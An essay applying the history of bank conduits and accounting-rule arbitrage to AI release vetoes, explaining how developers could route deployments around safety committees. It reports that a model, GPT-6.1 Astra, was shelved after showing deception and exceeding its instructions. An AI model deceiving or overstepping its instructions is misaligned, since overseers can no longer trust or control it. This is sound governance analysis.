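# Regulatory arbitrage in finance and medicine: lessons for AI release vetoes

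## Release vetoes and regulatory arbitrage: the basic ideas

A release veto is the power of a board committee or safety body to block or delay the deployment of an AI model. Some AI developers have created this power internally so that someone other than the people selling a model has a say in its release. Management can defeat a veto openly by overruling it, or less visibly by deploying the model in a way the veto doesn't cover. Suppose a committee reviews every public release, but the company instead supplies its new model to forty large customers under private contracts. The model is then in use without the committee's review, even though nobody has disobeyed the committee.

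Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the form of an activity so that a rule no longer applies, while its economic or practical substance stays the same. Release vetoes are only a few years old and have almost no track record, but finance and medicine have a long history of regulatory arbitrage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks put assets into separate legal entities to get around capital rules, and they later ran trades through foreign subsidiaries to escape American rules on swaps. Patients get drugs by several routes that skip full approval for the use in question, and some of these routes are legitimate. Regulators responded to all of these practices, with uneven results.

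### Who holds a release veto now

The best-documented release veto belongs to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also left the committee that year. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns.

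The similarly named Safety Advisory Group is a staff body that ranks below the board committee. Its members come from across the company, and it evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Unlike the board committee, which can delay a launch, the group only advises.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied first, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to:

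- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board.
- It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, both at the parent and at "controlled affiliates".
- A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.

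The last of these is the strongest, because a committee that could only enforce published thresholds would have to approve any model that passed the tests, even if its members were uneasy about it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power to halt a release, and adds that the corporation's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so it cannot weaken the veto in secret.

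When Fortune (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had used this power, he would not say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. So the power exists in practice as well as on paper, but which models the committee delayed, and why, remains undisclosed.

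The two groups opposed much of the restructuring and judged OpenAI's conduct harshly, but one of their complaints is easy to check. The memorandum refers to a written board consent and a contract for the details of the committee's authority, but reproduces neither in full. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

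Other developers have placed the decision elsewhere. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. This duty to inform is weaker than a board veto. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a listed level of dangerous capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety argument for it adequate. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these versions show where a veto can sit, but not reliably who holds one today.

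### A release held back: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially in handling tasks without human help.

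Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

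The decision was a real sacrifice. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It is less clear that the decision was a veto in the strict sense. Jackson treats it as the company's own, apparently unilateral, and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. He objects that a private company should not make such a call alone. A management that shelves its own product on its safety staff's advice has shown restraint, but that is little evidence of what would happen if a committee said no to a management that wanted to launch.

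OpenAI also said it would keep using the same base model, the general-purpose trained network underneath the finished product, to build later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. Seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next Astra model, with its own assessment of dangerous capabilities and a separate section on internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it. None of this suggests evasion, since a veto is supposed to lead a developer to fix the model and try again. But a decision against releasing one version covers only that version. The base model remains in the company, where staff and software agents may be using it.

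### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

The standard definition of regulatory arbitrage comes from the law professor Victor Fleischer. In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), he says it happens when parties exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". They restructure the deal to reduce or avoid regulatory costs, without "unduly" altering its underlying economics. The word "unduly" is needed because restructuring nearly always costs something and changes the deal in some way. The test is whether the parties still get substantially what they wanted while reducing or avoiding regulatory costs.

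*Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) gives the example of a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under bank capital rules. The bank that issues it benefits from both classifications. It deducts the payments from its taxable income, as a borrower would, and its supervisor counts the money raised as loss-absorbing capital, like shareholders' funds.

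Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the opportunity it exploits. A trader who buys gold where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive pushes the two prices together until there is no profit left. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that a price difference created by regulation, which he calls a wedge, can persist. Exploiting the difference doesn't close it, because the rule that created it remains in place. Similarly, a company that has avoided a review by relabeling a launch has the same reason to relabel the next one.

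Regulatory arbitrage is different from open breach. If a committee blocks a model and the company releases it anyway, the company has broken the rule, and the remedy is enforcement. In arbitrage, the rule never applied, at least as literally worded, so better enforcement of the same wording would not help.

The other is legitimate restructuring, and here the line is harder to draw. A developer that retrains a model to remove a dangerous ability, and so falls below the threshold for review, has changed the substance, and the threshold has worked as intended. American courts have drawn the same distinction in tax cases for decades under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010. They ask whether the taxpayer had a purpose other than saving tax, and whether the transaction accomplished anything apart from its tax effects. If it lacked the necessary substance,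 they deny the tax benefit. Both questions carry over fairly well to a model launch. A reviewer could ask whether the company would have chosen this form if no review had existed, and whether the form changed who can use the model, or what it can do, in a way that affects the risk.

Many cases will give mixed answers. A company may give a model to a few dozen outside testers before general release out of caution, and may also notice that no committee has to approve this. Such restricted-access release, to selected users before or instead of the general public, can be both a safety measure and a bypass. Scholars disagree about how much blame the bypass deserves. Cauble concludes that inconsistent classification is not necessarily a problem in itself, which seems right because there may be good reason for rules with different purposes to classify the same thing differently. Partnoy takes a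 harder line in his abstract, where he wants scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and to ask, among other things, whether the decision-makers reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the favorable treatment. For a release veto, this suggests keeping records of why a company chose one form of launch over another, since beliefs are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

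The term "regulatory arbitrage" stretches a little when it is applied to company rules instead of law. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, uses it in the usual way, for companies exploiting differences between countries' AI laws. A release veto is mostly a private rule, and the company that must obey it also helped write it and interprets it day to day. That makes arbitrage easier. An AI developer may be able to avoid the veto just by calling something a preview, whereas a bank that wants a different regulator may have to set up a subsidiary abroad.

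### The four parts of a review

A review can be bypassed through its trigger, the entities it covers, its exemptions, or the information that reaches the reviewer.

The **trigger** is the event or threshold that makes a review compulsory. OpenAI's 2024 announcement referred to "major model releases", so somebody has to decide which releases count as major. A capability threshold is another kind of trigger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That rating required stronger safeguards. Triggers can also come much earlier than release, which limits what a company can do with a model before anyone has to review it. OpenAI's *Towards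 safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

A veto's reach also depends on the **entities covered**. OpenAI's committee oversees the parent and its controlled affiliates, so coverage depends on control. Read literally, this would exclude a joint venture in which OpenAI held a minority stake, as well as an independent company that licensed the model. Accountants have argued over the same question in setting rules for consolidation, which determine when a company must count another entity's assets, debts and results as part of its own.

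An **exemption** is a permitted way to act without full review, usually for a limited purpose. Most reviews need some exemptions, because a complete ban on running an unapproved model would also stop researchers from testing it. Internal deployment can work as an exemption even when nobody has written one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does extend to internal use. But its newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California and EU rules, largely covers models deployed externally, according to Not For Private Gain. The newer framework is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California law, so internal use is governed more by company policy than by law.

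Finally, a veto depends on the **information** the reviewer receives. A committee with unlimited power to stop releases can still miss the one it should stop if nobody tells it what the tests found. Kolter may attend all of the corporation's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. This access is generous, but it is limited to what reaches the directors, so he would not receive a test result that stopped at middle management. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them investigate.

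### How to tell whether a countermeasure worked

A countermeasure is a rule or practice adopted to stop activity from being routed around a review. It is easy to announce one and surprisingly hard to say whether it succeeded. Four questions help:

1. Did use of the route fall?
2. Did the risk come back under review?
3. Did the activity move elsewhere?
4. Did the fix last?

In the earlier example of the company with forty private customers, the board might now require a review before anyone outside the company gets access. Unreviewed contracts would then drop to zero, which would answer the first question but little else. The company may now be submitting these launches to the committee, which puts the risk back under review. Or it may have started running the model itself and selling the customers its output, so that no outsider ever has "access". The count is zero in both cases. A fall can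 also have causes unrelated to the rule, such as a collapse in demand, so the timing matters, and so does what happened at similar firms that the rule did not reach.

The third question also applies to claims of displacement, which people tend to assume without showing it. Ilya Beylin, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2018, described the threat that financial institutions will move to escape regulation as "real but exaggerated". Moving has costs, and some firms stay put and comply. A claim of displacement therefore needs evidence that the activity turned up somewhere else.

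The older literature is pessimistic about whether countermeasures to regulatory arbitrage last. Macroresilience's *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency-Resilience Tradeoff* (2009) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo, who wrote that attempts to close gaps in the regulation of securitization, the repackaging of loans into tradable securities, were "quickly and repeatedly overtaken by innovative arbitraging measures". The same post quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who warned that financial regulation, unlike a math problem, does not stay solved, because firms adapt to each new set of constraints and keep seeking the best return within them. A countermeasure's apparent success after one year is therefore weak evidence that it will last, since it faces a harder test once firms' lawyers have had time to study it closely and there is money to be made from a way around it.

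## How banks used conduits to avoid capital rules before 2008

Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the international standard of 1988, the minimum was 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Shareholders' money costs more than borrowed money, so banks had a reason to hold assets where the full 8% did not apply.

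Conduits let banks avoid capital rules. A conduit is a special-purpose entity, a company that exists for one narrow task. A bank sponsors it to buy long-term assets with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. By July 2007, conduits had about $1.3 trillion of short-term debt outstanding, more than the roughly $940 billion of US Treasury bills outstanding.

### How a conduit worked

*Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) gives the example of Ormond Quay, a conduit that the German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank set up in May 2004. Sachsen chose the conduit's investments. By July 2007, Ormond Quay held $11.4 billion of securities, all rated AAA, the top credit rating, and mostly backed by home loans and commercial mortgages.

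The conduit Ormond Quay paid for its assets by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on those assets. The main buyers of such paper were money market funds, which invest spare cash for savers and companies and may buy only highly rated debt. Ormond Quay had $12.1 billion of paper outstanding and only about $36 million of equity.

The most detailed study of conduits, *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), covers all 938 that the rating agency Moody's rated between 2001 and 2009. It found that conduits typically bought assets with three to five years to run and financed them with paper lasting 30 days or less, so they had to keep borrowing from new lenders to repay the old ones. This was normally easy because the sponsoring bank promised to repay the paper if the conduit could not. In return, the bank charged a fee or kept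 the conduit's profits.

If investors refused to renew their loans, the conduit needed cash to repay all the commercial paper falling due. It could try to sell its assets, but in a falling market they would sell for less than it owed. The bank then had to pay the investors in full under its guarantee, and was left with the assets and any losses on them.

### The capital charge on $1 billion of loans

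Suppose a bank lent $1 billion to companies. Regulators gave ordinary corporate loans a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needed capital equal to 8% of the full amount, or $80 million.

If the bank instead put the same loans in a conduit, it could give investors a liquidity guarantee, a promise to repay maturing paper as long as the conduit's assets were not formally in default. To calculate the capital required, regulators first multiplied the guaranteed amount by a "conversion factor". *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2004), a joint rule of the four federal bank regulators, set this factor at 10% for guarantees of up to a year. The $1 billion therefore counted as $100 million, and the bank had to hold 8% of that, or $8 million, in capital. Before the rule took effect in September 2004, the factor was zero.

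| How the bank held the exposure | Capital for $1 billion of corporate loans | Capital for $1 billion of AAA securities (20% risk weight) |
|---|---|---|
| On its balance sheet | $80 million | $16 million |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | $80 million | $16 million |
| In a conduit, with a short-term liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| The same, at the 20% factor first proposed | $16 million | $3.2 million |
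| The same, at the 10% factor adopted | $8 million | $1.6 million |

The real charge was often higher, because most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5% to 10% of their assets. That guarantee carried the full charge, which would raise the total from $8 million to between about $12 million and $15 million.

Even so, the relief probably decided whether a conduit was worth running. Acharya and colleagues estimate, based on the few banks that disclosed the figure, that conduits earned about 0.1% a year, or $1 million on $1 billion of assets. They assume that capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt, so holding $80 million of capital would cost an extra $4 million and the conduit would lose money. With $8 million of capital, the extra cost is only $400,000. The proposed 20% factor would have doubled this to $800,000, leaving a profit of only $200,000. These rough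 figures ignore running costs, but they suggest that a modest change in the factor could have mattered a lot.

### Why the guarantee covered almost all losses

Regulators required less capital for a liquidity guarantee because they thought it covered delays, where a conduit's borrowers would repay but only after its commercial paper fell due. A credit guarantee obliged the bank to pay regardless of the condition of the assets, so it required as much capital as holding them directly.

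The distinction depended on what counted as default, and banks chose definitions that took a long time to meet. For unrated assets, default usually meant that the share of late payments had passed a preset level. For rated assets, it meant a downgrade below investment grade, which for an AAA security is a fall of many notches. The conduits' commercial paper had a median of 28 days left to run, so it would probably mature before the assets met either definition.

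Suppose a conduit's borrowers stop paying today. The money market funds hear about it and decline to renew, and within about a month all their paper has matured. The loans are late but not yet in default, so the guarantee still applies and the bank repays the funds in full. By the time the loans meet the definition of default, the funds have their money back and the bank bears the loss.

The 2004 rule did little to prevent this. To qualify for the lower charge, a guarantee could not fund assets that were 90 days or more past due. The regulators had proposed 60 days, but five commenters objected that this was too strict for some kinds of loan. Both limits were far longer than the maturity of most commercial paper. The regulators also knew that these guarantees carried credit risk. When they explained the rule, they described a bank having to buy assets from a conduit "at the first sign of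 deterioration" in the assets' quality.

### The 2004 decision

Conduits nearly lost their advantage after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar entities that its accounts left out. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued FIN 46. This rule required a company to consolidate an entity if the company bore most of the entity's risks or rewards. Many banks would have had to put conduit assets on their balance sheets and hold full capital against them.

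In October 2003, bank regulators moved to prevent that by temporarily letting banks leave these assets out of their risk-based capital calculations. They made the exclusion permanent in July 2004. Some in the market saw the temporary measure as a "relief package to the conduit industry", according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*. The regulators argued that a sponsor's risk was usually limited to the guarantees it had given, so it made more sense to require capital against those guarantees.

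This argument was reasonable if the charge matched the risk. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS had proposed a 20% factor, and seven commenters called it too high, citing low past losses. One added that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The regulators largely agreed and cut the factor to 10%, which they noted was closer to the capital that banks set aside internally for these guarantees. But the low losses came from years in which lenders had kept renewing, so they were weak evidence of what would happen if all the lenders stopped.

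American banks still had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, and the regulators refused to exclude consolidated conduits from it. Banks got around this by avoiding consolidation. They sold outside investors an "expected loss note", which absorbed a conduit's losses up to the amount expected from past default rates, while the bank bore any loss beyond that. FIN 46 then no longer required the bank to consolidate the conduit. Because past defaults had been rare, the notes amounted to only about 0.1% of conduit assets, by one estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite.

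Citibank restructured its two large conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. Bank of America also kept about $45 billion of conduit assets off its balance sheet in 2004 and consolidated less than $8 billion. FIN 46 was a direct response to Enron, and within about a year the largest banks had restructured most of their conduits to avoid it.

### Which banks used conduits

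Outstanding commercial paper issued by conduits in the American market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Commercial banks sponsored about 74% of the worldwide total at the start of 2007. Citigroup was the largest sponsor, with $92.7 billion of conduit paper compared with $90.9 billion of core regulatory capital. ABN Amro of the Netherlands came second with $68.6 billion, more than twice its capital. Bank of America, HBOS and JP Morgan each had over $40 billion.

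Acharya and colleagues calculated how much more capital the 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed if their conduit assets had carried the full 8% capital charge. The total was $69 billion, or 6.1% of the capital they had. Some smaller banks would have needed the largest increases relative to their capital. Sachsen Landesbank would have needed 79.9% more, compared with 1.5% for BNP Paribas.

Banks and other sponsors used four types of guarantee. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest and shows what happened to investors. The amounts come from Moody's data, which give a slightly higher total than the Federal Reserve's $1.3 trillion.

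| Guarantee | What it promised investors | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Repayment whatever the state of the assets | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | Repayment unless the assets were already in default | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
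| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | Cover for only part of the vehicle's debt | $104 billion | 16.6% |

An SIV resembled a conduit but also issued longer-term debt that the bank did not guarantee. According to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2010), an earlier version of the study, the bank guaranteed around 25% of an SIV's debt.

### The run of August 2007

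On August 9, 2007, BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, because it could no longer value the securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Money market funds stopped renewing the conduits' paper when it matured.

Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, measured the run on each program using records of almost 700,000 transactions. They counted a run as starting in a week when a program sold no new paper even though at least 10% of its existing paper fell due, and as ending when the program sold paper again. More than 100 programs, about a third of the market, suffered runs within weeks, and few recovered. In the early weeks, investors abandoned many programs without much regard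 to what each held. The market shrank by $350 billion in five months.

The strength of the bank's guarantee made a large difference to whether investors ran. "Securities arbitrage" conduits bought rated securities and had full liquidity support from a bank. These conduits and SIVs each had roughly a quarter of their assets in mortgage securities without government backing, but Covitz and colleagues found that investors ran only from the SIVs. Most SIVs had little exposure to subprime mortgages, the riskiest home loans, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis, as quoted by Crane Data.

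Investors as a group lost very little. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. This figure may be too high, because Acharya and colleagues counted a closed conduit as a default unless they found a statement that it had repaid everyone. They estimate that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while investors lost at most $5.2 billion.

The estimates of sponsors' losses assume that conduits lost 5% or 15% of their assets, since hardly any bank published the real figure. State Street did, and its reported loss works out at about 23% of conduit assets before tax. The study's introduction attributes all of the estimated $68 billion to $204 billion in losses to commercial banks, but its breakdown by sponsor puts their share at $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion.

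A 5% loss on the bank's $1 billion of loans would be $50 million. The full capital charge of $80 million would have absorbed that loss, but $8 million would not. A 15% loss, or $150 million, would have exceeded even the full charge. Acharya and colleagues accept this, and argue that a full charge would mainly have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

Share prices are better evidence of who bore the risk, because they don't depend on assumed loss rates. Over the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. No such gap appeared in the seven months before. Sachsen could not honor its guarantees and was rescued on August 17.

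Citigroup had made a similar promise on short-term paper backed by repackaged mortgage securities. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter from the FCIC inquiry, describes its "liquidity puts", under which Citibank agreed to buy the paper if nobody else would. In 2007 all of it came onto the bank's balance sheet.

An internal committee had to review every new financial product at Citigroup, and it is the closest parallel to a release veto in the history of conduits. Nobody bypassed the committee, but it approved the puts as low risk because it had looked at the credit quality of the underlying securities and not at what would happen if the whole market stopped buying. Citibank's regulator knew about the puts too, but its enforcement order over the bank's dealings with Enron addressed only whether the bank had a process for reviewing such products.

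### Capital relief or ordinary funding?

Conduits also had an ordinary commercial purpose. The largest group in July 2007, with about 45% of the American market, was "multi-seller" programs, which bought unpaid invoices and loans from many companies. A manufacturer could sell its invoices to get cash without waiting for its customers to pay. Banks also had a good reason to guarantee the conduits' commercial paper, since they often knew more about the assets than investors did and would choose them more carefully if they stood to lose money.

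The market's history suggests that capital rules mattered too. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the post-Enron review raised the prospect of higher capital charges, and started growing again in late 2004. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms, which faced looser capital rules, did not turn to liquidity guarantees in the same way.

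This timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the 2004 decision caused the boom. The decision raised the capital charge on short-term guarantees from zero to a tenth of the full amount. If it encouraged banks, it probably did so by ending the threat of much stricter treatment. Mortgage lending was also booming in these years, and Covitz and colleagues report that programs with nonbank sponsors grew even faster than the rest between 2004 and 2007, which relief from bank capital rules doesn't explain well.

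Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues found that banks in these countries sponsored no conduits, while Acharya and Schnabl say more cautiously that the two countries had "little conduit activity".

This comparison is only limited evidence that refusing the relief kept banks out of conduits. In January 2007 Italian banks sponsored only about $1.4 billion of paper and Swedish banks $1.7 billion, against $204.5 billion for German banks, although the economists name only Spain and Portugal as European countries that refused the relief. Some banking systems evidently stayed out of conduits for other reasons. The comparison also counts only conduits, so it can't show whether Spanish and Portuguese banks took similar risks in other ways.

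The most persuasive test compares individual banks. Acharya and colleagues followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006, and found that those with less equity relative to their assets issued more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which protected investors about as well but didn't reduce the capital banks had to hold. If weaker banks had only wanted cheap funding, either kind of guarantee should have suited them. However, banks issued so little paper with credit guarantees that a similar pattern would have been hard to detect.

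The relationship also largely disappeared when the economists used the official capital ratio instead of equity to total assets. They had expected this because conduits made the official ratio look healthier. Their reasoning is plausible, but it means this version of the test could hardly have produced evidence against their explanation.

These findings are good evidence that capital rules influenced which guarantee banks chose. They are much weaker evidence of how much of the lending would have happened anyway, because one transaction could both finance a customer and avoid capital requirements. A 2003 Moody's guide explained that a bank had to hold capital against a direct loan to a company, but could finance the same customer through a conduit without holding any extra capital.

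The evidence also does not settle whether bankers understood the danger. Acharya and Schnabl list other possible causes, including thin profits on ordinary lending, short-sighted management and the expectation of a government rescue, and call for more research to separate them. Acharya and colleagues add that poor risk management may have led banks to overlook the risk in their guarantees. These explanations are compatible with regulatory arbitrage, since banks had the same reason to prefer the cheaper guarantee whether or not they understood its risk.

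## How accounting and capital rules were rewritten to reach off-balance-sheet vehicles

FASB and the American bank regulators needed two attempts to bring conduits onto bank balance sheets. FIN 46, the 2003 rule, relied on a calculation that let banks keep conduits off their balance sheets by selling one small note. In 2009 and 2010 the rule-makers replaced the calculation with a judgment about who controls a vehicle, and three large banks alone added more than $300 billion of assets to their balance sheets. Companies outside banking have to make the same judgment, and Meta's financing of a $27 billion data center is a good test of how much discretion it leaves them.

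### The expected-loss test

Until 2003, a company could usually leave a special-purpose entity (SPE) out of its accounts if outsiders had put in equity worth at least 3% of the SPE's assets. FASB replaced that rule with FIN 46 on January 17, 2003 (Ellis 2003, *FASB Interpretation No. 46*), and issued a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December.

The new rule covered "variable interest entities", or VIEs. These are entities whose shareholders have put in too little money for the entity to finance itself without other support, or lack the powers, risks or rewards that owners normally have. Voting shares reveal little about who stands behind such an entity, so FASB looked for whoever stood to "gain or lose the most", in the words of CFO magazine. The test worked as follows:

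- A company that would absorb most of the VIE's expected losses had to consolidate it.
- If nobody would absorb most of the losses, the duty fell on any company that would receive most of the expected returns.
- If one company had most of the losses and another had most of the returns, the one with the losses had to consolidate, as the Journal of Accountancy explained.
- If nobody had most of either, nobody had to consolidate, according to projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*.

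While the rule was still a draft, Sam Pilcer of Moody's estimated that consolidation would cut J.P. Morgan Chase's tier-1 capital ratio, a core measure of a bank's strength, from 8.3% to 7.8%. Institutional Investor's *Is the Financial Accounting Standards Board overreacting to Enron's manipulation* reported his estimate and his view that other sponsors would have similar problems.

### How an expected loss note satisfied the test

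Suppose a bank sponsors a conduit with $1 billion of assets, guarantees its commercial paper and keeps its profits. The bank sells a hedge fund a $1 million note that absorbs the conduit's first losses. The bank's analysts foresee three possible outcomes and calculate the expected loss by multiplying the loss in each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

| Outcome | Probability | Total loss | Hedge fund's loss | Bank's loss |
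|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A few defaults | 49.9% | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Crash | 0.1% | $200 million | $1 million | $199 million |
| Expected loss | | $699,000 | $500,000 | $199,000 |

The hedge fund bears about 72% of the expected losses, so the bank does not have to consolidate the conduit. In a crash, however, the fund loses $1 million and the bank loses $199 million. (FIN 46's official formula measured losses against the average forecast. That changes the amounts, but the fund still bears most of the expected losses in this example.)

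The bank could keep nearly all of the conduit's profits without consolidating it, because the test gave losses priority over returns. Even at 20% interest, the note would cost the bank only $200,000 a year. But the bank needed a single buyer. If two funds had each bought half the note, nobody would have held most of the expected losses, and the bank would have had to consolidate because it received most of the returns.

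The result also depended heavily on the bank's own estimate of the chance of a crash. If its analysts had put that chance at 1%, and the chance of a few defaults at 49%, the bank would have borne 80% of the expected losses and failed the test. The result changes at a crash probability of about 0.25%, or one year in 400, and a few decades of data can't show whether the true probability is higher or lower than that. An AI developer is in a similar position when it estimates its own model's risk and compares the estimate with a fixed threshold for review.

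### How banks responded to FIN 46

GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* described a plan, which structurers and accountants were still working on, to "make hedge funds consolidate the deal." *CFO* reported that some critics saw continued off-balance-sheet activity of this kind as a risk to the financial system.

The best evidence on the banks' response comes from *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (Bens and Monahan, 2008), which studied sponsors of conduits under FIN 46 and its Canadian counterpart. It found that the volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, mostly because North American banks cut back their sponsorship. The same banks also carried out costly restructurings to avoid consolidating conduits.

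FIN 46 temporarily reduced the use of conduits before it took effect. A weak economy may have contributed, since companies were borrowing less, but the cuts came mainly from banks in the two countries that were changing their accounting rules, which suggests that the rule changes mattered too. The conduit market was growing again by late 2004.

The technique also spread to Europe. GlobalCapital's *European Banks Seen Selling Expected Loss Notes* quoted a London lawyer who was working with two French banks on ways to keep vehicles off the balance sheet under international accounting standards, which are separate from the American ones. One German bank with an American listing had already issued expected loss notes to American investors.

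FIN 46 also required a company to repeat the test only when specific events occurred, such as a change in the vehicle's contracts. This weakness became important in 2007. The *Briefing Document* on the 2009 standards notes that some companies did not reconsider whether to consolidate as expected credit losses rose sharply. In the example, the chance of a crash could have risen from 0.1% to 10% without obliging the bank to repeat the test.

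### The 2009 test of power and exposure

In 2008, FASB proposed replacing the test. The Senate Banking Committee's *Transparency in Accounting* (2008) records a September 18 hearing on the proposals, held three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Senators wanted to know how off-balance-sheet vehicles had contributed to the securitization of risky assets, and how delaying the new rules would affect investors and the industry.

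FAS 166, one of two standards FASB issued in June 2009, abolished an exemption for "qualifying" special-purpose entities (SPEs). These were passive vehicles that held assets such as mortgages or credit card loans and operated under rules fixed in advance. Under the exemption, a bank that sold loans to such a vehicle did not have to consolidate it, whatever the bank's share of the losses.

FAS 167 replaced the expected-loss calculation for most other vehicles. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) wrote it into the American accounting code. A company must now consolidate a VIE if it has both:

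- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance, and
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the VIE.

Under this test, the $1 million note does not help the bank. The bank chooses the conduit's assets and arranges its funding, so it has the power. It could also lose $199 million, which is significant even if the bank thinks a crash is very unlikely. Selling the hedge fund a larger share of the expected losses would not help either, because the fund has no say in how the conduit operates. The bank must also keep its conclusion up to date and disclose more about its involvement with such vehicles.

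A test of power is harder to satisfy with a token transaction than a numerical test, which gives firms a precise target to design around. But it is also less predictable. An auditor can check the arithmetic of a numerical test, while a test of power relies much more on the company's own account of which activities matter most, and two honest accountants can reach different answers on the same facts.

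### The 2010 capital rule

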